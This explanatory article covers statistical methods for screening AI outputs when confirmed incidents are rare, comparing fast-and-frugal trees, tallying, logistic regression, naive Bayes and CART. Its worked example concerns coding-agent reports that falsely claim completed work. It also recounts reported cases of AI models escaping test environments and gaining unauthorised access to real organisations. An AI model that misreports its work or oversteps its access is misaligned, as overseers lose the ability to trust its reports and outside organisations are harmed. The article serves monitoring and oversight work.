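# Screening AI outputs for problems when few labelled incidents exist

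## Why rare problems are hard to screen for

Output screening means checking what an AI system produces so that people can look closely at the small part that may have gone wrong. The outputs may be chatbot replies, generated code or the logged actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Nobody can read every output, so an operator uses a screening rule, which passes each one or flags it for human review. The rule uses cues, which are features of an output that bear on whether it has the problem. Cues are usually answers to yes/no questions. For a tutoring chatbot that must not mishandle a student's mention of self-harm, one cue might be whether the reply names a crisis line, and another might be whether it changes the subject.

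A positive, or incident, is an output that reviewers have confirmed has the problem. Every other output is a negative. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are positives. It is usually tiny for serious problems, which causes most of the difficulty in screening for them.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose reviewers have read 10,000 outputs and confirmed 20 positives, a prevalence of 0.2%. A screening rule, run on the same outputs, gives these counts:

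| | Positives | Negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Passed | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The rule flags 18 of the 20 positives, so its sensitivity, or recall, is 90%. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 negatives, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Although both figures look respectable, only 18 of the 517 flagged outputs are positives, so its precision is 3.5%.

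The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events of any kind, is

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is prevalence, s sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. When p is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The formula also shows where improvement has to come from. Perfect sensitivity would lift precision in the example only to 3.9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would lift it to about 27%. For half the flags to be real, the rule could afford to flag just 18 of the 9,980 negatives, a false-alarm rate of 0.18%.

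A precision of 3.5% is still 17 times the prevalence. A reviewer would read about 29 flagged outputs for each positive found, compared with 500 outputs chosen at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when an output is flagged. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, considered detectors that block users' prompts outright, and judged even a 5% false-alarm rate unacceptable because so many harmless users would lose service. Where a flag only puts an output in a queue, false alarms use up reviewers' limited time. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe a set of language-model judges that check the output of MagicSchool, a suite of AI tools for schools. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, often several on the same case, and an audit upheld 24 of them, a precision of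 0.6%.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a rule sorts correctly, hides the problem completely. The rule in the table is 95.0% accurate. A rule that passes everything, and so never finds an incident, is 99.8% accurate. Real detectors have shown the same effect in a milder form. Hu and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, on 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts. At its best threshold it was 95.5% accurate, but passing every prompt would have scored 92.9%. With the false-alarm rate held to 0.1%, Llama Guard caught 5.25% of the toxic prompts, about 19 of them. (These were prompts, not outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.)

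AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, is a better summary than accuracy. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so a useless rule that passes everything can't score well just because problems are rare. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many false alerts a detector will raise when problems are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879, which most readers would consider decent. With attacks at 2% of the traffic and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

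The formula doesn't show that a rule's false-alarm rate depends on which negatives it is applied to. In that experiment, the detector's precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% when the negatives were all ordinary harmless records, but 3.9% when they were all "hard" negatives, harmless records that are difficult to tell from attacks. A precision figure from one product may therefore not hold for another, even if the prevalence is the same.

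A rule looks especially good on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The rule in the table would have a precision of about 95% on such a set. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) reasonably uses a balanced set to study covertly manipulative outputs, because natural traffic lacks reliable labels and researchers can't control how often the behaviour appears in it. In open-ended conditions, detectors that had looked strong in the controlled ones either overwhelmed the auditors with false alarms or missed the rare cases that mattered.

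### Why more negatives barely help

A dataset of 20 positives and 9,980 negatives gives only a rough estimate of how much more often a cue appears among positives than among negatives. If the cue is truly present in around half of each group, the uncertainty in the measured difference (its standard error) is about 11 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from having only 20 positives. Ten times as many negatives would leave the standard error at about 11 points, while 20 more positives would reduce it to about 8.

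Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this for logistic regression, a model that estimates a weight for each cue and turns the weighted sum into a probability. In the usual theory, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of examples. Wang showed that when positives become an ever smaller share of a growing dataset, the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of positives instead. A later review, *A Selective Review on Statistical Methods for Massive Data Computation* (2024), treats this as the standard account of rare-event data.

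In Wang's simulations, the datasets grew a thousandfold, from 1,000 examples to 1,000,000, while the average number of positives grew only eightfold, from 20 to 160. The squared error in the cue's weight fell about ninefold, close to the increase in positives.

Most of the negatives are unnecessary. In a simulation with 100,000 examples, about 400 of them positive, Wang discarded nine tenths of the negatives and still estimated the weight almost as well. Keeping only about as many negatives as positives did lose information, so it makes sense to keep many more negatives than positives, but not all of them. Copying the positives to even up the two groups is common, but it adds no new information, and Wang showed that it can make the estimates worse.

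The theorem describes what happens as the number of positives grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for a file with five or ten. Estimates from so few positives can go wrong in ways that large-sample theory does not describe, which makes the theorem, if anything, too optimistic for such files.

Having few positives also makes it hard to measure how well a finished rule works. The 90% sensitivity in the table is based on 20 positives, and by a standard exact calculation the true figure could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Rohlfs and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their judges on synthetic examples of severe failures, each of which a human reviewer had confirmed. The judges caught every example, but one judge was tested on only 12, so its true capture rate could be as low as 73.5%. For the judge tested on 79, the lower bound is 95.4%.

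The number of labelled incidents can overstate how much is known about a problem, because twenty incidents from one faulty feature are less useful for predicting the next problem than twenty unrelated ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, cautions that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately.

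### How incident files become skewed

In practice, an output is labelled positive only if somebody notices a problem, and people notice some kinds of problem far more readily than others, so the labels can be wrong as well as few.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six stages a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The biases at these stages multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of clearing each stage and a slow, diffuse harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of such replies would enter the database, but fewer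 than 2% of the diffuse harms would. Mengesha and colleagues expect diffuse harms to go missing, such as a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, make a similar point about the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and so leans towards surprising and controversial incidents.

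A company's private incident file has different gaps from a public database. Complaints come from users who realise that something went wrong and bother to report it, so a user whom a chatbot has gradually made dependent on it may never complain.

Earlier screening also biases the labelled data. If reviewers read only what the old filter flagged, every labelled positive has the features that filter looks for, and a new rule built from those labels will mostly relearn the old one. If the filter blocks outputs outright, nobody finds out which of the blocked ones were harmful. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often cannot fix the problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists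 social-media moderation and financial auditing among the fields where it occurs.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, produces positive examples on demand, but those examples reflect the testers' idea of the problem. Srivastav and colleagues induced manipulative replies on chosen topics, trained simple text classifiers on them, then tested the classifiers on other topics. For several kinds of manipulation, the F1 score (an average of precision and sensitivity that runs from 0 to 1) dropped below 0.15, because the classifiers had largely learned to recognise the topic rather than the manipulation.

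Some of the "negatives" are incidents nobody has noticed. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs, making up three incidents, involved a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to real organisations. Before the search, all six runs would have counted as negatives. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach, out of three, had not noticed anything.

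In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A much wider scan then covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Its first stage passed 9.2 million to a second review, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The number of positives in a set of transcripts therefore depends partly on how severe an output must be to count.

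Hidden incidents do limited harm to a screening rule if every true case has the same chance of being noticed. A model trained with the unnoticed cases as negatives will give probabilities that are too low, but by the same factor everywhere, so it still ranks outputs in the right order. This follows from *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for data in which only some of the true cases are labelled. The ranking can be wrong when the chance of being noticed varies with the kind of case. Bekker and Davis describe one common pattern, in which true cases that resemble harmless ones are the least likely to be labelled. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, say that most data of this type has some such bias.

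If 20 outputs have a problem, ten of them blatantly and ten subtly, and reviewers notice a blatant case 80% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time, they will on average label eight blatant cases and one subtle case as positive. The other eleven will be labelled negative. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give a subtle case one eighth of the score of a blatant case that was just as likely to be real. A rule that caught every blatant case and no subtle ones would have a sensitivity of 89% when measured against the labels but a true sensitivity of 50%, and the labelled data alone would not reveal the difference.

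### Fixing the rule or estimating it

Someone with thousands of negatives and a handful of skewed positives can build a screening rule in two broad ways. They can fix most of the rule in advance, using knowledge of how the problem arises to choose a few cues that ought to matter, and then check those cues in a set order or count them. Or they can fit a statistical model that estimates from the data how much weight to give each cue.

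A model estimated from few positives can overfit, which means it learns coincidences in its examples along with the real pattern. Suppose there are five positives and 200 candidate cues, each present in half of all outputs and unrelated to the problem. By chance, about six of those cues will be present in all five positives. Having thousands of negatives doesn't help rule these cues out. Each cue is present in only half of the negatives, so its presence in every positive looks more significant. A model free to use those six cues will fit the labelled examples well but do badly on new outputs.

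Fixing the rule in advance avoids much of this, but the rule then depends on its author's judgement. One of the rubrics that Rohlfs and colleagues wrote for their judges treated three or more phrases of praise in a short span as a sign of sycophancy. This reasonable-sounding rule wrongly flagged warm, specific feedback on students' work. An author can also use prior knowledge to include a cue for a harm that nobody has yet reported, which estimation cannot do. But authors may not think of such harms, because the vivid incidents that fill the file also shape what people look for.

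Estimation may still work with so few positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results for probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, when negatives are plentiful. However, one of the test problems was spam, which current models recognise easily. Most direct comparisons between fixed and estimated rules come from outside AI. Which kind of rule works better depends on how many positives there are, how good the prior knowledge is, and how well a model can be kept from fitting chance patterns.

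## How the competing rules are built

The competing rules are easiest to compare when they are all applied to the same data. This section uses an invented dataset, small enough to check by hand, of 200 reports in which a coding agent describes the work it has finished. Reviewers have compared each report with the log of what the agent did. Ten reports, the positives, claim work that the agent did not do. A prevalence of 5% is high for a serious problem, but it keeps the counts readable.

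The reviewers also recorded three cues for each report:

- **Cue A:** the report mentions a test, but the log contains none.
- **Cue B:** the log contains an error that the report omits.
- **Cue C:** the report claims completion while tasks are still open.

Three yes/no cues can combine in eight ways. In the table below, 110 means that A and B are present and C is absent.

| Pattern (ABC) | Positives | Negatives |
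|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 3 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 |
| 011 | 1 | 4 |
| 010 | 0 | 32 |
| 001 | 0 | 14 |
| 000 | 1 | 130 |

Adding up the rows shows how well each cue would do alone:

| Cue | Positives with it | Negatives with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 10 of 190 | 80% | 94.7% | 44.4% | 98.9% | 87.4% |
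| B | 7 of 10 | 38 of 190 | 70% | 80.0% | 15.6% | 98.1% | 75.0% |
| C | 5 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 50% | 90.0% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 70.0% |

A cue's positive predictive value is the precision of a rule that uses only that cue. For example, 8 of the 18 reports with cue A are positives. The negative predictive value is the share of reports without the cue that are negatives. A worthless cue would score about 95% on this measure, because 95% of all the reports are negatives, so the high values for all three cues are less impressive than they look. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the cues in the order A, B, C.

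Working from counts makes such figures much easier to get right. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment on the predictive value of a cancer test, in which 16 of 24 physicians found the right answer when given counts, while 1 of 24 came close when given the same information as percentages.

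Every result below comes from the same 200 reports that the rules were built on, so new reports would probably bring more errors.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree checks cues one at a time in a fixed order. At every cue except the last, one answer leads to a decision and the other leads to the next cue. At the last cue, both answers lead to a decision. Each answer that leads to a decision is called an exit, so a tree with m cues has m + 1 exits.

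Here is a liberal tree, meaning one that flags readily:

1. If A is present, flag the report.
2. Otherwise, if B is absent, pass it.
3. Otherwise, flag it if C is present and pass it if not.

Step 1 flags 8 positives and 10 negatives. Step 3 adds the reports with pattern 011, one positive and four negatives. The tree therefore catches 9 of the 10 positives with 14 false alarms. The positive it misses shows none of the cues, so no rule based on these cues could catch it without also flagging the 130 negatives that also show none of them.

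A strict tree checks the same cues in the same order, but has different exits:

1. If A is absent, pass the report.
2. Otherwise, if B is present, flag it.
3. Otherwise, flag it if C is present and pass it if not.

This one catches 7 positives with 3 false alarms. Its precision is 70%, compared with 39% for the liberal tree.

The liberal tree has the same shape as a well-known tree that Green and Mehr published in 1997 for patients arriving at hospital with chest pain. Their tree sends a patient to coronary care if a particular change shows on the electrocardiogram. Without that change, the patient goes to coronary care only if chest pain is the main complaint and at least one other warning sign is present, and otherwise goes to an ordinary bed. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) gives the counts for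 the 89 patients behind the tree. It classed all 15 patients who had a heart attack as high risk, along with 35 of the 74 who did not.

Trees can also save work, because many cases never reach the later cues. The strict tree checks an average of 1.1 cues per report, since it classifies 182 of the 200 reports at the first cue. The liberal tree checks an average of 2.1. The difference matters if somebody has to read a log to check each cue, or pay for a language model to do it.

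### What the exits do

With three cues in a fixed order, the first two exits can each be a flag or a pass, which gives four possible trees:

| Exit at A | Exit at B | What the tree flags | Positives caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Any cue present | 9 | 60 |
| Flag | Pass | The liberal tree's choices | 9 | 14 |
| Pass | Flag | The strict tree's choices | 7 | 3 |
| Pass | Pass | All three cues present | 3 | 0 |

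Each tree in the table raises fewer false alarms than the one above it, and catches the same number of positives or fewer. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, proved that this always happens. When two trees have the same cue order, the one that flags at the first cue where their exits differ will catch at least as many positives and raise at least as many false alarms, whatever the later exits are.

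This is because, among the cases that reach that cue, one tree flags every case that has the cue and may later flag some that lack it, while the other passes every case that lacks the cue and may flag only some of the rest. The first tree therefore flags everything that the second one flags. The result can be counterintuitive in longer trees. For example, a five-cue tree with a flag exit at the first cue and pass exits at the next three is more liberal than a tree with one pass exit followed by three flag exits.

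Changing a tree's exits can greatly change how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. *Creating FFTs with FFTrees()* (Phillips and Neth, 2025) shows seven trees built from data on 150 patients, 66 of whom had heart disease. All seven check their cues in the same order. The strictest tree finds 21 of the 66 patients and raises one false alarm, while the most liberal finds 64 and raises 56 false alarms.

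Cue order affects how well a tree separates positives from negatives. If the liberal tree checked B before A, it would catch 8 positives with 39 false alarms, which is worse on both counts. In simulations, Luan and colleagues found that trees generally separated the two groups best when the most discriminating cues came first. But the order of the last few cues sometimes makes no difference. After checking A, the liberal tree flags a remaining report only if B and C are both present, so it can check them in either order. In such cases, the question that takes less work to answer can go first.

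### How software chooses the order and the exits

A person can write a tree by hand without any data. Several procedures instead build one from labelled cases, and the 200 reports show how differently these procedures behave when positives are rare.

Two of the earliest rules, max and zig-zag, appear in *Categorization with limited resources* (Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike, 2008). Both need little more than the predictive values in the cue table.

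Max ranks each cue by whichever of its two predictive values is larger. The cue gets a flag exit if that is the positive value and a pass exit if it is the negative value. In the example, the negative value is larger for all three cues, so Max builds the strictest tree in the table, which catches only 3 of the 10 positives. With 95% of reports negative, a cue could get a flag exit only if nearly every report that had it was positive. In real medical data, Woike and colleagues also found that trees built this way had few false alarms but low sensitivity where fewer than 40% of patients had the disease.

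Zig-zag avoids the problem by alternating flag and pass exits. For each flag exit, it uses the remaining cue with the highest positive predictive value, and for each pass exit, the one with the highest negative predictive value. If the first exit is a flag, the result is the liberal tree. If it is a pass, the cue order is A, C, B, which gives the same decisions as the strict tree. One version of zig-zag chooses the first exit by finding the largest predictive value, positive or negative, of any cue, which here gives the strict tree's decisions.

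Woike and colleagues also tested a procedure that takes prevalence into account. When positives are the minority, it starts with a run of pass exits. The length of the run is |log₂ b| rounded down, where b is the prevalence. At 5% the formula gives four, but only three cues are available, so every exit before the last cue is a pass. At 0.2% it gives eight. Long runs of pass exits suit someone who wants the highest accuracy, which is a poor goal when positives are rare.

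Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, introduced two procedures that let the user say how much a miss matters. They come with a free package, also called FFTrees, for the statistical language R. The default procedure, ifan, works as follows:

1. For each numerical cue, find the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy.
2. Rank all the cues by balanced accuracy and keep the best four.
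3. Build a tree for every possible arrangement of exits, keeping the cue order fixed. With k cues there are 2^(k−1) arrangements.
4. Remove the lower part of a tree if too few cases reach it. The default minimum is 10% of the data.
5. Choose the tree with the highest weighted accuracy, w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity, where w is the weight the user gives to sensitivity.

With equal weights, ifan chooses the liberal tree, whose weighted accuracy is 91.3%. If the user wants to put more weight on avoiding false alarms and sets w to 0.2, the strict tree scores slightly higher than the liberal one (92.7% against 92.1%), but ifan would not return it under the default settings. Only 18 of the 200 reports (9%) have cue A, so step 4 removes everything below A. The remaining one-cue rule catches 8 positives with 10 false alarms and scores 91.8%, so ifan would choose the liberal tree.

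The FFTrees source code applies this limit to the number of undecided cases, counting both positives and negatives. When incidents are rare, a good first cue often leaves a small group of suspicious cases that need a closer look, but the default limit stops the tree there. Incident screening therefore needs a lower limit.

The other procedure, dfan, recalculates the value of each cue as the tree grows, using only the cases that are still undecided. This lets it find a cue that works well only in combination with another. After the liberal tree's first step, 182 reports remain. C has a balanced accuracy of 70% on these reports and B has 65%, so dfan would check C second. But only two of the 182 reports are positives. Phillips and colleagues warn that searching for such interactions may turn up ones that are not real, which is why max, zig-zag and ifan all evaluate each cue on its own.

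The current package offers only ifan and dfan, since FFTrees no longer supports max and zig-zag.

### Tallying and take-the-best

Tallying counts the cues that are present, giving each the same weight, and flags the report if the count is high enough. In the example, a tally that requires at least two cues catches 8 positives with 7 false alarms. Requiring only one cue gives the same results as the most liberal tree, and requiring all three gives the same results as the strictest.

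Whoever builds a tally still has to choose the cues, decide which answer to each cue counts as a warning, and set the number of warnings required. If all three choices come from prior knowledge, the rule can be built without labelled positives, and data is useful only for testing it.

Take-the-best has a different job. It compares two objects and decides which one is higher on some scale, such as which of two cities is larger. In output screening, it could decide which of two reports a reviewer should read first. It has three parts:

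- **Search rule:** look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
- **Stopping rule:** stop at the first cue that is present in one report and absent in the other.
- **Decision rule:** choose the report that has the cue. If no cue separates the two, guess.

The validity of a cue is the share of correct choices among the pairs that it can separate. The example has 10 × 190 = 1,900 pairs of one positive and one negative. Cue A separates 1,460 of them, and in 1,440 of those the positive has the cue, so its validity is 98.6%. The validity of B is 90.3% and that of C is 90.0%, so the order remains A, B, C, although B and C are nearly tied. Take-the-best usually doesn't need to examine all the cues (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005), and here A alone settles more than three quarters of the pairs.

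Sorting all the reports this way puts the eight patterns in the order of the first table, from 111 at the top to 000 at the bottom. As in alphabetical order, the second digit matters only when the first digits are the same. Woike and colleagues describe a proof that every fast-and-frugal tree amounts to cutting such a list at one point, flagging everything above the cut and passing everything below it. The strict tree cuts the list after 101, and the liberal tree after 011.

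### A tree as a weighted sum

Trees look very different from statistical models that add up weighted cues, but a tree's decisions can always be written as a weighted sum. Give A a weight of 4, B a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1, and count each cue as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 4A + 2B + C

The patterns, from 111 down to 000, then score 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The liberal tree flags every report that scores at least 3, and the strict tree flags only those that score at least 5.

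The weights work because each one is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. B and C together can add only 3 points, so a report with A always scores higher than one without it. Likewise, C can never make up for the absence of B. Weights with this property are called noncompensatory. Woike and colleagues give the general result that every fast-and-frugal tree has a noncompensatory weighted sum that makes the same decisions, and every such sum with a threshold has a matching tree.

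The tally gives each cue a weight of 1, so two weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one, which is the only reason its results differ from those of the two trees. All three rules flag the patterns 111, 110 and 101, and all three pass 010, 001 and 000. They differ on the eight reports that have only A and the five that have B and C without A. The liberal tree flags both groups, the strict tree flags neither, and the tally flags only the five with B and C.

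The trees' weights are closer to the truth if A is much stronger evidence than B and C combined, while the tally's equal weights are closer if the three cues are about equally informative.

### Logistic regression and the ridge penalty

The formula for logistic regression, where p is the probability that a report is a positive, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃C

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number b₀ sets the odds for a report with no cues, and the other three numbers are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the four numbers that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For the 200 reports, the result is approximately

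ln(p / (1 − p)) = −6.0 + 4.2A + 2.1B + 2.2C

A report with no cues has a fitted probability of about 0.25%. If the other cues stay the same, cue A multiplies the odds by about 67, B by about 8 and C by about 9. The fitted probabilities add up to the same totals as the data, which are 10 for all reports, 8 for reports with A, 7 for reports with B and 5 for reports with C.

The model becomes a screening rule once somebody chooses a threshold. If it flags every report with a probability above 50%, its decisions match the strict tree's. With a threshold of 10%, they match the liberal tree's. In the model, unlike in the trees, B and C together weigh almost exactly as much as A, so the two patterns that the two trees disagree about get nearly the same probability, around 15%.

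With only ten positives, the standard errors for B and C are both about 1, while their weights differ by 0.1, so the data can't show which of the two cues deserves more weight. With fewer positives or more cues, the fitting can fail completely.

A ridge penalty makes the weights less sensitive to the sample by pulling them towards zero. Ordinary logistic regression maximises the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the observed labels. Ridge regression maximises

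log-likelihood − (λ/2)(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which usually doesn't apply to b₀. Larger weights increase the penalty, so the fitted model has a large weight only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that increase. At λ = 0 the result is ordinary logistic regression. As λ grows, the weights approach zero and every report's probability approaches 5%, the overall prevalence.

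With λ = 1, the weight of A falls from 4.2 to 2.5, and the weights of B and C both fall to about 1.2. The probability for a report with all three cues drops from 92% to 64%. A threshold of 50% would now flag only the three reports with all three cues, so the threshold needs to be chosen after the penalty is applied. The weight of A is now slightly greater than the weights of B and C combined, and the weight of B is slightly greater than that of C. The penalised model therefore ranks the eight patterns in the same order as take-the-best.

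Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the labelled data into parts, fit the model on all but one part, test it on the part left out, and repeat this for each part and for several values of λ. With ten positives and five parts, each test would include only about two positives.

### Naive Bayes

The most flexible way to use the cues is to look up each pattern in the table and read off its share of positives, which Woike and colleagues call profile memorization. No method fits known data better, but there are soon too few examples for each pattern. Even with three cues, the estimate for pattern 101 depends on two reports. With 10 cues there would be 1,024 patterns, and most would have no positives.

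Naive Bayes gets round this by treating the cues as independent of each other among the positives, and also among the negatives. It then needs only two figures for each cue, plus the prevalence, which comes to 21 numbers for 10 cues. It starts with the overall odds of a positive and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each cue:

odds = (positives / negatives) × ratio for A × ratio for B × ratio for C

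When a cue is present, its ratio is the share of positives that have it divided by the share of negatives that have it. When the cue is absent, the ratio uses the shares that lack it. For pattern 011, the calculation is

(10 / 190) × (0.20 / 0.947) × (0.70 / 0.20) × (0.50 / 0.10) = 0.194

Odds of 0.194 are a probability of 16%. The next table compares the probabilities from the three models.

| Pattern | Positives / negatives | Logistic regression | Ridge (λ = 1) | Naive Bayes |
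|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 / 0 | 92% | 64% | 93% |
| 110 | 3 / 2 | 57% | 36% | 61% |
| 101 | 1 / 1 | 60% | 34% | 60% |
| 100 | 1 / 7 | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| 011 | 1 / 4 | 15% | 13% | 16% |
| 010 | 0 / 32 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 001 | 0 / 14 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 000 | 1 / 130 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Naive Bayes with a threshold of 15% makes the same decisions as the two-cue tally. Its probabilities are close to those of ordinary logistic regression because the invented cues are nearly independent within each group. Real cues are often correlated within a group. For example, when an agent's run crashes, it may leave both an error in the log and a list of open tasks, and naive Bayes would count these as two separate pieces of evidence. Logistic regression estimates the weights together, so it can give overlapping cues less weight if there are enough positives to show the overlap.

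If a cue never appears among the positives, any output with that cue gets a ratio of zero for it, which makes the whole product zero regardless of the other cues. With only a handful of positives, a cue can easily be missing by chance. The usual remedy is to add a small number, often 1, to each count before calculating the shares.

### Ordinary classification trees

CART (classification and regression trees) is a standard method for building decision trees from data. In a CART tree, both answers to a question can lead to further questions, and the two branches can use different cues.

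At each step, CART makes the split that leaves the resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of positives in a group. It is zero when a group contains only positives or only negatives. For all 200 reports it is 0.095. Splitting on A lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, to 0.064, while splitting on B or C would lower it only to about 0.09, so CART splits on A first. It then repeats the process within each branch, splitting the reports with A on B and those without A on C.

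The tree grows until the groups are pure or too small to split, or until no cues are left. A large tree is likely to overfit, so the method then prunes splits that improve the fit too little to justify the extra size. Each final group gets its majority label.

The majority rule can miss positives when they are rare. After the first split, the group with A contains 8 positives and 10 negatives, so a tree that stopped there would flag nothing. Splitting that group on B produces one group with 6 positives and 2 negatives, which the tree flags, and another with 2 positives and 8 negatives, which it passes. None of the groups without A comes close to a positive majority. If pruning then removes the splits on C, the tree flags only reports that have both A and B, catching 6 positives with 2 false alarms.

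CART can be made more liberal by weighting misses more heavily. If one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, a group needs only one positive for every ten negatives to be flagged. A fully grown tree would then flag the same five patterns as the liberal fast-and-frugal tree. But it would flag pattern 100 because of a single positive among eight reports, and pattern 011 because of a single positive among five.

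## Theory: when a simpler rule predicts better from few examples

The fully grown CART tree flagged reports that had cue A alone because one of the eight in the sample was a positive. In another sample of 200 reports from the same agent, that group might have had no positives, and the tree would have passed all of them. A rule fixed in advance would have made the same decision both times, though possibly the wrong one. Statistical theory measures errors due to the particular sample and errors built into the rule on the same scale, so we can work out when a fixed or simple rule should predict better.

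### Bias, variance and noise

Let y be 1 if an output is a positive and 0 if it is a negative, and let f be the true probability of a positive among outputs with a given pattern of cues. A method estimates f from a training sample, and its estimate f̂ changes from sample to sample. Let f̄ be the average of f̂ over all possible samples of the same size. The error on a new output then has three parts:

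y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂)

The next step is to square both sides and average over new outputs and training samples. The cross terms disappear, because y − f and f̄ − f̂ each average zero and are independent of each other, while f − f̄ is a constant. This leaves

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the average of (y − f)², which no method can reduce. Bias is f − f̄, the error that remains after averaging the estimate over all samples. Variance is the average of (f̂ − f̄)², or how much the estimate varies from one sample to another.

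Suppose the true share of positives among reports with cue A alone is 15%, and someone has eight such reports to estimate it from. They could use the share in the sample, ignore the sample and always answer with the overall prevalence of 5%, or take the midpoint of the two. The table leaves out the noise, which is 0.1275 in every case.

| Estimate | Bias² | Variance | Total with 8 reports | Total with 80 reports |
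|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the sample | 0 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 | 0.0016 |
| Always 5% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Midpoint | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | 0.0065 | 0.0029 |

With eight reports, a fixed guess that is wrong by ten percentage points is more accurate than the unbiased sample share, and the midpoint between the two is more accurate than either. With 80 reports, the sample share is the most accurate of the three. Some weighted average of the sample share and the fixed guess is always more accurate than either alone. The best one gives the sample share 39% of the weight with eight reports and 86% with 80, but calculating these weights requires knowing the true share, which nobody does in practice.

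The same trade-off affects the choice of a model's form. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrated it with London's mean daily temperatures for 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves built from powers of the day number, to random samples of 30 readings. A polynomial's degree is its highest power, and each extra degree adds one number to estimate. Each extra degree also made the curve fit the sampled readings more closely, but predictions for other days were best at degree 4 and got worse at higher degrees.

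Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so the prediction error in that experiment cannot be split into bias and variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a town whose temperatures follow a known curve of degree 3, and again drew samples of 30 noisy readings. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they cannot match the true curve. From degree 3 upwards, the bias was zero and the variance kept growing. Degree 3 predicted best, as expected, but degree 2 did better than degree 10, even though only degree 10 of the two can reproduce the true curve.

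### Why yes/no decisions are different

A screening rule doesn't need an accurate probability. It needs the probability to fall on the right side of a threshold. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, worked out what this does to the formula. With a threshold of 50%, the chance of a wrong decision for a given pattern of cues is

|2f − 1| × (chance that f̂ is on the wrong side) + unavoidable error

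Bias and variance now matter only because they change the chance that an estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If the estimates are normally distributed, that chance depends on how many standard deviations their average is from the threshold.

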